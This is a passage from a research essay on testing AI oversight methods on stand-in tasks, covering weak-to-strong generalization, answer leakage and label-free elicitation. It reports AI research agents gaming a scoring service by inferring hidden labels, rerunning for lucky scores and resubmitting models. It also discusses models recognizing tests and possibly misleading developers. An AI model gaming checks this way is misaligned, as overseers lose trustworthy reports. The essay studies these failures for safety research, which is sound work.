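The human result is uncertain. A paired test that corrects for multiple comparisons gives p = 0.028 for the improvement from debate, which is reasonable evidence that people learned something, though they were still wrong about four times in ten even in the best of these single-judge setups. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, and with groups of 92 and 80, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points in favor of consultancy to 24 in favor of debate. There were only ten topics, and the researchers wrote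 the statements themselves without having experts check them. When judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on another, their accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

### How weak the substitute should be

A supervisor can be too strong for the experiment, like the two participants Bowman and colleagues dropped, or too weak to provide a useful signal. In chess, the smallest supervisors produced almost no weak-to-strong generalization. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the weak supervisor must be fairly accurate and well calibrated (its confidence must match how often it is right), and that the strong model should not be trained on weak labels for too long. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate also works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither very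 small nor very large, though they did not vary the gap deliberately.

The gap in ability between supervisor and model that matters is the one people will face, not the one at which a method works best. Nobody knows how large it will be. Burns and colleagues assume, for planning purposes, that the first models able to do alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, and they suggest a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective compute. Their experiments covered wider gaps, but there is no established way to express a person's ability in terms of compute.

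People and small models are also weak in different ways. A person who can't follow a proof still understands what a proof is for and what the user wants from it. A small language model may misunderstand the question as well as the answer. That makes it a worse supervisor than a person in this respect, so experiments with it may be too pessimistic. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point, that human labels are unlikely to be entirely meaningless, but adds that people's biases and differences in expertise need their own methods. This error is in the opposite direction to the one from copying, and only an experiment on human labels could show which is larger.

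In 2023, Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders (about eight years old) supervise the strongest available models, to see if the results resemble those with small models. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment since, though it would be simple. The children would label a few thousand school questions. The experimenters would prepare two more sets of labels with the same number of errors, one from a small model and one with the errors placed at random, then train a copy of the strong model on each of the three sets. If PGR was about the same for the children's labels and the small model's, the small model would be a fair substitute on that task. If it was much lower for the children's labels, the published results would be too optimistic.

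Adults without specialist knowledge might be a better choice than children. Models have probably read far less text by eight-year-olds than by adults, and the tutoring experiment suggests that they are not good at guessing a student's mistakes. Models might therefore copy children less than they would copy adults. Adults will also be the ones supervising advanced AI, and they get plenty of questions wrong. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 43% of the exam questions incorrectly on their own.

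## How hidden answers reach the method or the model

A stand-in experiment hides the answers from the supervisor, but the answers still exist. They may be on web pages in the model's training data, and the experimenters see them whenever they score a result. On a task no human can check, neither source has the answers. Any part of a method's score that depends on leaked answers will therefore disappear on the tasks people want to use the method for.

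### Answers in the training text

Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Burns and colleagues list leakage from this text as one of two main differences between their weak-to-strong experiments and supervising a superhuman model. One dataset they used was SciQ, a set of simple science questions. They think GPT-4's pretraining text very probably contained questions like these, at least in some reworded form.

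Memorized answers can raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) without any improvement in the method. Suppose a weak supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, a strong model trained on its labels is right on 70%, and the same model trained on correct labels is right on 80%, so the PGR is 0.5. Now suppose the strong model has also memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions and gives them after either kind of training. It is then right on 76% with weak labels and 84% with correct ones, and the PGR rises to 0.67.

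Researchers have measured this effect by planting answers in training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models whose pretraining text included copies of the MATH test problems. Their scores on MATH rose, but tests on modified versions of the problems showed that they had memorized the answers rather than become better at mathematics. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes inserting answers from seven benchmarks, some 4 times and others up to 144 times. The more often an answer appeared, the more it helped. The effect faded as the model trained on other text, but for the answers that appeared 144 times it did not disappear completely. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrased or translated test questions also inflate scores.

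Sometimes the leak is obvious. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of their averages because it had trained on nine of the ten, including some of the test questions. When simply asked the questions, that model was right 87.9% of the time, compared with an average of 62.8% for the other five.

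Researchers usually can't tell whether a model saw the hidden answers during training. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that Llama-2 had memorized some of their test answers. They add that the problem affects even models with public training data, because there is no reliable way to find test questions in it.

### Memorized answers and general skill

Experimenters need to remove only the advantage a model gets from having seen the test. They shouldn't try to remove knowledge such as chemistry learned from textbooks, because the model would also have it in real use and can apply it to new questions, including questions nobody can check.

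It can be hard to tell whether a model scores well because it has seen the test material or because it is more capable. HellaSwag, one of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used, asks a model to pick the most likely continuation of a short passage. Some passages come from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and others from ActivityNet, a collection of video descriptions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, notes that models with high HellaSwag scores tend to do much better on the WikiHow passages. They may have read those pages in pretraining, or larger models may be better at that kind of passage. The report does not settle which explanation is right, and it recommends using different sources for pretraining and testing.

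Burns and colleagues also raise a concern that would remain even if every test question were new. Pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, such as answers to science questions on forums, so weak labels may only need to steer a model toward human-level performance it has already seen. Nobody has written such examples of superhuman performance. A model might acquire superhuman abilities in another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and those abilities might be harder to bring out.

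The chess task in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" shows that pretraining data can help a model with a task without directly containing the answers. GPT-4's pretraining text included chess games, but only between players rated 1800 or higher, who are at least strong amateurs. The games recorded the moves people played, which were not always the best ones, but they still gave the models a good deal of skill. In some cases, a strong model with no fine-tuning solved more puzzles than a copy fine-tuned on a much weaker model's labels.

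Burns and colleagues suspect, but had not tested, that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since a prompt works best when it resembles something the model has read. If they are right, this matters for Hase and colleagues, whose main experiments only put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt.

In the image experiment, two stronger models outperformed AlexNet after training on its labels. This partly tested whether weak labels can bring out an ability that a model has never seen demonstrated. The two models had learned from pictures alone, using a label-free method called DINO, so their success is evidence that weak labels can do this. But the categories were kinds of object, which are visible in the pictures, so a model that learns to tell pictures apart may come close to them unaided. The quality of a research plan is probably much less obvious from its text than the kind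 of object is from a picture.

### How much pretraining weak-to-strong generalization needs

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues studied when during pretraining a model becomes able to outperform a weak supervisor. They took 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each copy to judge which chat replies were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters.

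The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later copies overtook it, and then their accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each copy using correct labels. On the harmlessness data, the probe's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in how well the Pythia copies learned from weak labels. Probe accuracy predicted this better than the usual measure of pretraining progress, how well the model predicts text.

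They also proved a related result for a simplified mathematical model. A strong learner that starts from random settings learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. One that starts close enough to the right answer can outperform its supervisor, but the supervisor's bias eventually stops it from improving. Other theorists have found settings in which a strong learner outperforms its supervisor without pretraining. Yao and colleagues limit their claim to language models, and their language-model experiments covered only judgments about chat replies.

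The finding doesn't settle how much leakage inflates weak-to-strong results, because later copies have had more chances to memorize something useful from the text they read and also have better general skills. The link with internal activity suggests that skill matters a great deal, because the distinction between good and bad replies gradually becomes easier to read inside the model. However much leakage contributes, uncheckable tasks still pose a problem. If weak supervision works only when the model already represents the right answer clearly, developers need to know whether it does, and Yao and colleagues needed correct labels to find out.

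### Choices made with the answer key

Experimenters can also leak answers themselves, by using true labels to choose a setting. The clearest example is deciding when to stop training. Since a strong model often gets worse late in training, an experimenter with the answer key can check its accuracy throughout and keep the best version. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and measured how much it helps:

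| Task | Compared with | PGR gained by stopping at the best point according to true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Training to the end | 15 points |
| Language datasets | Stopping according to weak labels | 10 points |
| Language datasets, wide gap between models | Stopping according to weak labels | 15 points, or about 5 with the confidence term |
| Reward modelling | Training to the end | About 5 points |

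To avoid using the hidden answers, experimenters can hold back some of the supervisor's weak labels and stop training when the model agrees with them best. Burns and colleagues did this for their main language results and did not stop early at all for chess or reward modelling, so their headline figures do not include the gains in the table. They also report that reward modelling could reach a PGR of 30% to 40% with extra training on the chat text and stopping by true labels, but nobody could reproduce that figure on a task without an answer key.

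Hidden answers can also reach the method through choices that are easier to miss, such as how the data is balanced. In language datasets where one answer made up more than 55% of the examples, Burns and colleagues dropped examples until the two answers were equally common. Their confidence term then relied on this balance by treating the half of each batch that the strong model rated highest as correct. Nobody could balance the data this way on an uncheckable task, a problem Canavan and colleagues also raise. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of each answer from the weak supervisor's labels instead.

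Hidden answers can reach even a method that is supposed to need no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced, turns each question into a "yes" version and a "no" version. It then trains a probe on the model's internal activity to rate one version high and the other low, since only one can be true. The training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers used the correct answers to calculate the probe's accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. A probe that was right 29% of the time would therefore count as right 71% of the time.

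Choosing a probe's direction with true labels uses only one bit from the answer key. That bit decides whether a good probe is mostly right or mostly wrong, but it matters little for a probe that has found nothing. On 400 test questions, the better of two opposite sets of random guesses would score about 52% on average. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) also uses true labels to choose the direction, for simplicity.

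Researchers can avoid this in several ways. Burns, Ye and colleagues describe how to find the direction without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined with "and". The probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) get their direction from labelled examples of the kind they were trained on, which a supervisor would have if those tasks were checkable. Researchers can also choose the direction that agrees more often with a weak supervisor, which works if the supervisor is right more than half the time.

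### Scoring until something works

Experimenters learn something from the true labels each time they score a method, even if they never use those labels to choose a setting. If they try many methods and report the best score, some of that score will be due to luck.

Choosing the best of many methods by their scores on the hidden answers can inflate the result. As a rough calculation, suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each has an independent 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone would give the best of them a score of nearly 74%. With a weak supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, that method's PGR would appear to be 0.69 when it is really 0.5. Real methods tend to get the same questions right, which reduces the inflation, but people usually keep building on whichever method scored best, which increases it.

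Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they scored methods against true labels many times. To limit how much those labels influenced the methods, they tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the language datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language datasets.

Automated research makes repeated scoring much faster. In the Anthropic experiment by Wen and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days on tuning and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time.

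The agents found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it relied on that and ignored the weak supervisor. On coding, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often, or ran the code against tests. They retrained the same method with many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. They also used the returned scores to work out some of the hidden labels. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues used chat preferences for the main search partly because that data was harder to exploit.

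None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions barely helped, because the agents planned each submission more carefully. The tricks stopped only at extreme limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues concluded that their test set had essentially become a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

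They had also included test questions that were harder or came from different sources, but in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. The most common answer is often right on both ordinary and harder competition problems, but it would be wrong on a task where most attempts share the same mistake.

Testing the methods on new datasets was a better check. The best method also beat the human-tuned ones on mathematics and coding, which suggests that much of its success on chat data was real, since a lucky fit to the chat labels wouldn't help on other data. Wen and colleagues allowed some tuning on the new datasets but no changes to the method. If that tuning relied on PGR scores, the hidden answers for those datasets also influenced the results slightly.

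The search on chat data may also help explain why one of the top methods gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues mainly blame how they asked the model for its preferences, but they add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the datasets and models used to develop them. With only one trial of one method, we can't tell which explanation matters more.

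### Withheld tests in the follow-up

In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, took more precautions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. Another benchmark for each problem was completely hidden from them.

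On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests, and acknowledge that this turned it into a validation set. For an independent test they used Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem. In a comparison, methods that agents had developed on a single benchmark did not generalize.

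The agents still cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. They also point out that the best of about 150 scored methods will look better than it is.

In a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents worked to improve the Petri score directly. Their best attempt closed 65% of the measured safety gap, close to the released model's 72%. Because the agents were optimizing for Petri, this comparison is weaker evidence than the earlier audits.

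This experiment is a good example of how to keep test data separate, but it does not test supervision on uncheckable tasks. The benchmarks and audits could detect the bad behavior, so the agents had a usable signal throughout.

### Keeping the answers out

The best protection against memorized answers is fresh data. Hase and colleagues recommend test questions that are private or were collected after the model's pretraining cutoff. Older models help because more questions are new to them. Researchers can also encrypt a benchmark to keep its answers out of ordinary web text. None of these measures removes the advantage a model gets from having read the work of human experts, so an experiment can use entirely new questions and still be too easy.

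Experimenters can check each setting by asking whether a supervisor could have chosen it without the answer key. A supervisor could choose a stopping point from weak labels, or tune a method on easier tasks that people can check, but could not use true accuracy to choose the stopping point. Writing the choices down in advance also helps. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and could not edit the description afterwards.

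Researchers should score a method once on data that played no part in its development. During development, they can use as many other datasets with answer keys as they like. If they want to compare several methods, they should list them in advance and publish every score. Each fresh dataset can then be used for only one round of scoring, which is expensive when experts have to write the questions.

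A single score also has limited precision. On 1,000 questions, a method that gets 70% right has a margin of error of about 3 points, or about 0.14 in PGR if the weak supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart. To tell apart two methods that differ by less than that, researchers need more questions, because scoring the methods again on the same ones won't help.

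## What real uncheckable tasks contain that labelled datasets leave out

Fresh questions and careful scoring keep answers from leaking, but a test can still be too easy. Every question in it has an answer that somebody could write down, and datasets of such questions tend to have other convenient properties. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues list three that they call idealized: the training set has about as many right answers as wrong ones, no other feature stands out to the model more than truth does, and every question has an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues, from the same team, built datasets that each lack one of these properties and tried a range of methods on them, but no method did reliably well on any of the three.

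### Looking for answers that fit together

Most of these methods try to get a model's best answers without any labels. One is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), whose probe reads the model's internal activity and rates a "yes" and a "no" version of each question. Call the two ratings p₊ and p₋, each between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible over all the questions:

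(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two ratings add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The min term is zero when one of the ratings is 0, which stops the probe from rating everything 0.5. Researchers also subtract the average activity of the "yes" versions from the activity of each one, and do the same for "no", so that the probe doesn't just learn to tell the two words apart.

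Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for consistent labels instead of a consistent probe. Their method starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, preferring sets in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. It also applies simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same math problem can't both be right. The results were close to those of training on correct labels:

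| Dataset | CCS | Label search | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution to a math problem correct?) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA (is this answer true or a common misconception?) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca (which chat reply is better?) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |

The search even worked on a task that people did badly. Five annotators tried to identify which of two blog posts was by a man and were right about 60% of the time. A model trained on the search's labels was right about 80% of the time.

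Some of the success of label-free methods comes from the datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that on Alpaca, showing a model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several with correct labels, so a good score there is not hard to reach. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the answer key to tell which answers had the same true label. When they trained on the much larger sets of correct labels available for GSM8K and Alpaca, accuracy rose by about ten points, while most of their label-free methods didn't improve.

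Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the search was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they labelled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. The model had no way of knowing this, and the search did no better than guessing. The search can find only distinctions that are already salient to the model, meaning ones the model readily picks up when it sorts examples. The methods therefore depend on truth being the most salient distinction in the data.

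### Truth is not the only consistent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued against this assumption in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy CCS perfectly, even one that has nothing to do with which answers are right, such as having more than ten words. Suppose a probe rates the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 for every question with more than ten words, and does the reverse for every other question. The two ratings always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero and no probe can score better.

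The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler label-free methods sorted the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. A substantial number of CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word.

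Real data rarely has such an obvious distraction, so they replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice identified the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company, in which case she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The model saw a few of her answers and then a new text without her answer. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly gave the right topic.

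The probes may not have been tracking anyone's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the review experiment, a probe could have been detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. Their argument about future methods is more worrying. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. More consistency checks would rule out a feature like "Banana" but might not rule out consistent false beliefs. A method without labels could therefore end up reporting what people think, much as a strong model can copy its human supervisor's mistakes.

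The wording of the prompt also mattered. On TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to take each question literally made the methods more accurate, but nobody could have known which prompt to use without an answer key.

### A professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with more realistic distractions. Some methods put examples in the prompt, and others train probes without labels. One trains a probe on an easy labelled task, judging whether one number is larger than another, in the hope that the probe also works on harder tasks.

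In the first test, the model saw two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one of them correct, and had to judge which was better. The experimenters then made one of the solutions, chosen at random, stand out in one of three ways:

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions a professor who gave the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Stayed within 5 points |
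| One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The professor was right only half the time, so agreeing with the professor didn't help. In most ordinary datasets, the expert is usually right, so a method that followed the expert's opinion would score well. It would fail only where the expert was wrong, and those are the questions on which people most need a better answer.

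Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor did more damage because agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. They did not measure salience separately, though, so this is an after-the-fact explanation that would not have predicted the results.

Some distractions occurred naturally in the data. LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, has labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are unrelated to each other. Every method mostly identified leaning correctly when asked to, but when asked about accuracy, almost every method still gave answers that matched leaning better. In a set of comments from a news site, most methods asked to find sexually explicit comments matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for explicit content. The prompts were clear about what to look for, so clearer instructions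 would probably not have solved the problem.

### Mostly safe commands

Many of the most important uncheckable tasks involve rare events. If a company searches its records for cases where an AI agent did something harmful, nearly all of the records will show normal behavior, and the company won't know in advance how many harmful cases there are.

An unbalanced training set can make CCS fail because the method subtracts the average activity of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions. In a balanced set, half of the "yes" versions are true, so this removes the difference between the words "yes" and "no" and leaves the difference between true and false. If every training example is a correct solution, every "yes" version is true and every "no" version is false, so subtracting the averages also removes the difference between true and false. CCS and a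 related method did much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. By the same logic, they should also have done badly when every solution was wrong, but they did as well as on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising.

Their more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In some, the agent only did its assigned task. In others, it also downloaded and ran a harmless file that stood in for malware. The experimenters trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then scored them on new sequences using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

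With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Its score didn't depend on the balance of the command data, because it never trained on that data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached on a balanced set. Training on labels from an easy task can therefore avoid the problem of an unbalanced training set, but in this experiment the probe transferred well from numbers to commands only with the larger model.

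Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, that scores were already low with balanced training data because features such as length were salient. The dataset may also have made the task easier, since a method could have recognized some safe sequences by their style. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

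### Arithmetic mixed with politics

For questions that have no definite answer, the experimenters mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with liberal and conservative claims, such as a statement about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Canavan and colleagues measured whether methods were more confident about the arithmetic with a figure they call relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

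Var(G) is the variance of a method's ratings of the math solutions, and Var(X) is the variance of its ratings when half the examples are math and half are political. Some invented ratings show how it works:

| Ratings | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions +1, wrong solutions −1, all political claims 0 | 100% |
| Correct solutions +1, wrong solutions −1, liberal claims +1, conservative claims −1 | 50% |
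| All solutions +1, all political claims −1 | 0% |

Every method scored below 60%, although some told correct solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8. Their confidence on political claims was therefore about the same as on arithmetic. One method has the model label some examples, then puts those labels into the prompt for the next round. It ended up rating every liberal answer as correct. CCS failed by separating mathematics from politics instead.

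A probe trained with correct labels for the math and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did well, so the model contained the information a method needed. But training the probe required someone to decide in advance which questions had no right answer. On a real task, nobody has separated the very hard questions from the ones with no right answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies for all three problems, but the remedies helped only some of the time. They combined the ratings of many probes, hoping that at least some had found the truth, and they trained label-free probes together with labelled easy examples. On LIAR, only some combinations of probes followed accuracy more than political leaning, and those combinations did not avoid the distraction in the news comments.

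### When the answer key is what experts agree on

The experimenters could build these three problems into a dataset because they knew the right answers. They can't build in a mistake that every expert makes, because the answer key would contain it too. The ground truth in most datasets is what the people who wrote and checked the key agreed on. This is explicit in the Alpaca test, where Wen and colleagues counted a reply as better if it won a majority vote among four people.

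Scoring against expert agreement can rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose the experts are wrong about 50 of 1,000 test questions. A model that reports what experts believe scores 100%, and one that always reports the truth scores 95%, because its correct answers to those 50 questions are marked wrong. Experimenters who use expert labels to choose between ARC's human simulator, which reports what people would believe, and its direct translator, which reports what the model knows, will pick the human simulator.

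Real answer keys contain many errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K. In one arithmetic problem from another benchmark, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there, and the key gives nine as the number he brought. Careful checking can miss such errors. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert guided by statistical warning signs found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had overlooked. Many of the faulty keys came from the same mistake, which was to calculate constant-rate depreciation or growth as a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. A method that made the same mistake would have scored well on those questions.

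Answer keys written by specialists can be worse. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to check questions in their own subfields. In a benchmark of 50 condensed matter theory problems, 29 needed corrections and one had to be removed. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, only 116 of 202 remained. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on the first test and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the second.

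For four of the six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists in the audit reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had appeared to get wrong on every attempt. If the model and the key shared a mistake, the model's answer counted as correct and nobody reviewed the question. Reviewing such questions would have caught mistakes that some physicists recognize, but not a mistake they all share, such as the nineteenth-century belief in the aether.

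More experiments don't solve this if they all rely on the same experts. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about evidence that an AI system is safe. Ten papers that each suggest a low risk are reassuring if their possible errors are independent, but much less reassuring if all ten rest on one doubtful assumption. Similarly, if the answer keys of ten datasets contain the same expert misconception, a method that learned it would do well on all ten.

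Cleaning a dataset also makes it less like the tasks it represents. The physicists removed or repaired questions that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption, which is right when measuring how well a model solves physics problems. But a hard research question is often ambiguous, and working out what it means can be much of the work. A dataset with a perfectly reliable answer key would therefore contain none of the questions on which Canavan and colleagues found methods overconfident.

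### Failures that nobody discovers

In a stand-in experiment, researchers can see when a method fails because they have the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues saw such a failure when they tried to repeat the label search of Wen and colleagues on Alpaca. The accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it reached about 65% and slipped to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. If the Alpaca task had been uncheckable, the search would still have produced a complete set of labels, with no sign that most of them were wrong.

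Even without an answer key, some failures show up later, when somebody acts on the answer and it goes badly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works better in some fields than in others. Physicists can usually test a hypothesis, so they tend to find their mistakes, while psychologists often can't test theirs with confidence. Canavan and colleagues worry most about cases with no such feedback, such as using a label-free method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method misses them, the result looks the same as if there had been nothing to find. Developers may then keep using the method and extend it to more important tasks, since every result has looked fine.

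Datasets also differ from actual use because models can often tell tests from real requests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests, and the models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which recognition changed safety-related behavior, in different directions for different models, and one in which it had at most a small effect on answers.

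### Are the stress tests too artificial?

The tests by Farquhar and colleagues and by Canavan and colleagues are also stand-in experiments, since they have answer keys and the experimenters chose the distractions. Real documents rarely end in "Banana", and there is little need to rate arithmetic and gun policy on one scale. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic, and that the difference between the two kinds of question led some methods to sort examples by the dataset they came from. If labelled data can't show that a method works on uncheckable tasks, it may also seem unable to show that the method fails on them.

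But even if the experiments don't closely resemble real tasks, they support a narrower claim. The professor test kept the problems and solutions the same and added only a sentence about someone's opinion, so that sentence caused accuracy to fall by more than ten points. This shows that the methods depend on the prompt containing no opinion more salient than the truth. Anyone who wants to use them on an uncheckable task has to argue that the task meets this condition, whether or not it resembles the professor test.

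The experimenters also gave the methods help that wouldn't be available in a real task. For instance, they used the answer key to decide which end of each label-free probe's scale meant "true", and the probes still did badly.

Knowing which feature a method depends on is useful because people can sometimes look for that feature without knowing the answers. A developer who can't tell whether a thousand political claims are accurate can still tell which are left-wing. If a method's accuracy ratings match political leaning almost perfectly, something has probably gone wrong. This check avoids the extrapolator's circle, the need to know the answer before trusting the experiment, but it can only find failures. Ratings that don't match leaning could still match another feature nobody thought of.

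For the same reason, passing these tests would be weaker evidence than failing them. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could do well on all their datasets and still meet an unforeseen problem in use. They also didn't test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the model, and those may be more vulnerable or less vulnerable than the methods they tested. One commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues said that a method worth using would have to solve about 90% of the problem on realistic stress tests, including new ones that other people had built, without exploiting some difference between the tests and reality.

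## Stand-ins designed to come closer

Tests like the one with the professor's opinion make an ordinary dataset harder in one respect. Researchers can also use a different source of answers, such as a science the model has never read about or events that haven't happened yet. These designs bring a stand-in closer to a task nobody can check, but each fixes only part of the problem.

### Removing a field from the training data

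Experiments with weak supervisors rest on an analogy in which the non-expert is to the expert as the expert is to the truth. Roger (2024), in *Protocol evaluations*, argues that this analogy may be poor, partly because nobody knows how weak the weak supervisor should be. Roger suggests a closer one for a developer who wants an AI system to help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend:

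1. Remove string theory, a branch of theoretical physics, from the model's training data.
2. Train the model to do string theory research, using exactly the process planned for alignment research. Choose supervisors who know as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment, which Roger considers "not much".
3. Use the withheld texts to check whether the model's research was any good.

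The supervisors are people, so they make human mistakes. They are as capable as the people who will supervise the real work, and lack only knowledge that took others decades to build up. The developer can run the test on its strongest model, the one it plans to use, because a model used for alignment research loses little by not knowing string theory.

Nobody appears to have tried this yet, and the first step is hard because ideas from string theory turn up in mathematics papers, popular books and online arguments. If experimenters remove too little, the model will have been trained on some of the answers, and if they remove too much, it loses mathematics that it needs. The answer key would also be only the consensus of string theorists. Specialists can check the calculations, but no experiment has confirmed the theory, and the key would include any misconception they all share.

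Roger notes two other differences from real use. First, the test can't last as long. If a method causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in a test of 1,000 tasks. Roger suggests including more of the situations in which a disaster is likely. Second, a powerful model would probably notice the test, and one that was deliberately misleading its developers could do well on it to win their trust. Roger therefore treats the result as an estimate of how well the method works if the model isn't deliberately misleading its developers.

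### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Several groups have removed everything written after a particular date from the training data, instead of removing one field. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein put forward in 1915.

A model trained only on text from before a discovery can't, in principle, have memorized it. The answer key comes from later science, so it can contradict what every expert believed at the time. For example, an answer key from 1880 would count the existence of the luminiferous aether as correct, but a modern one would not.

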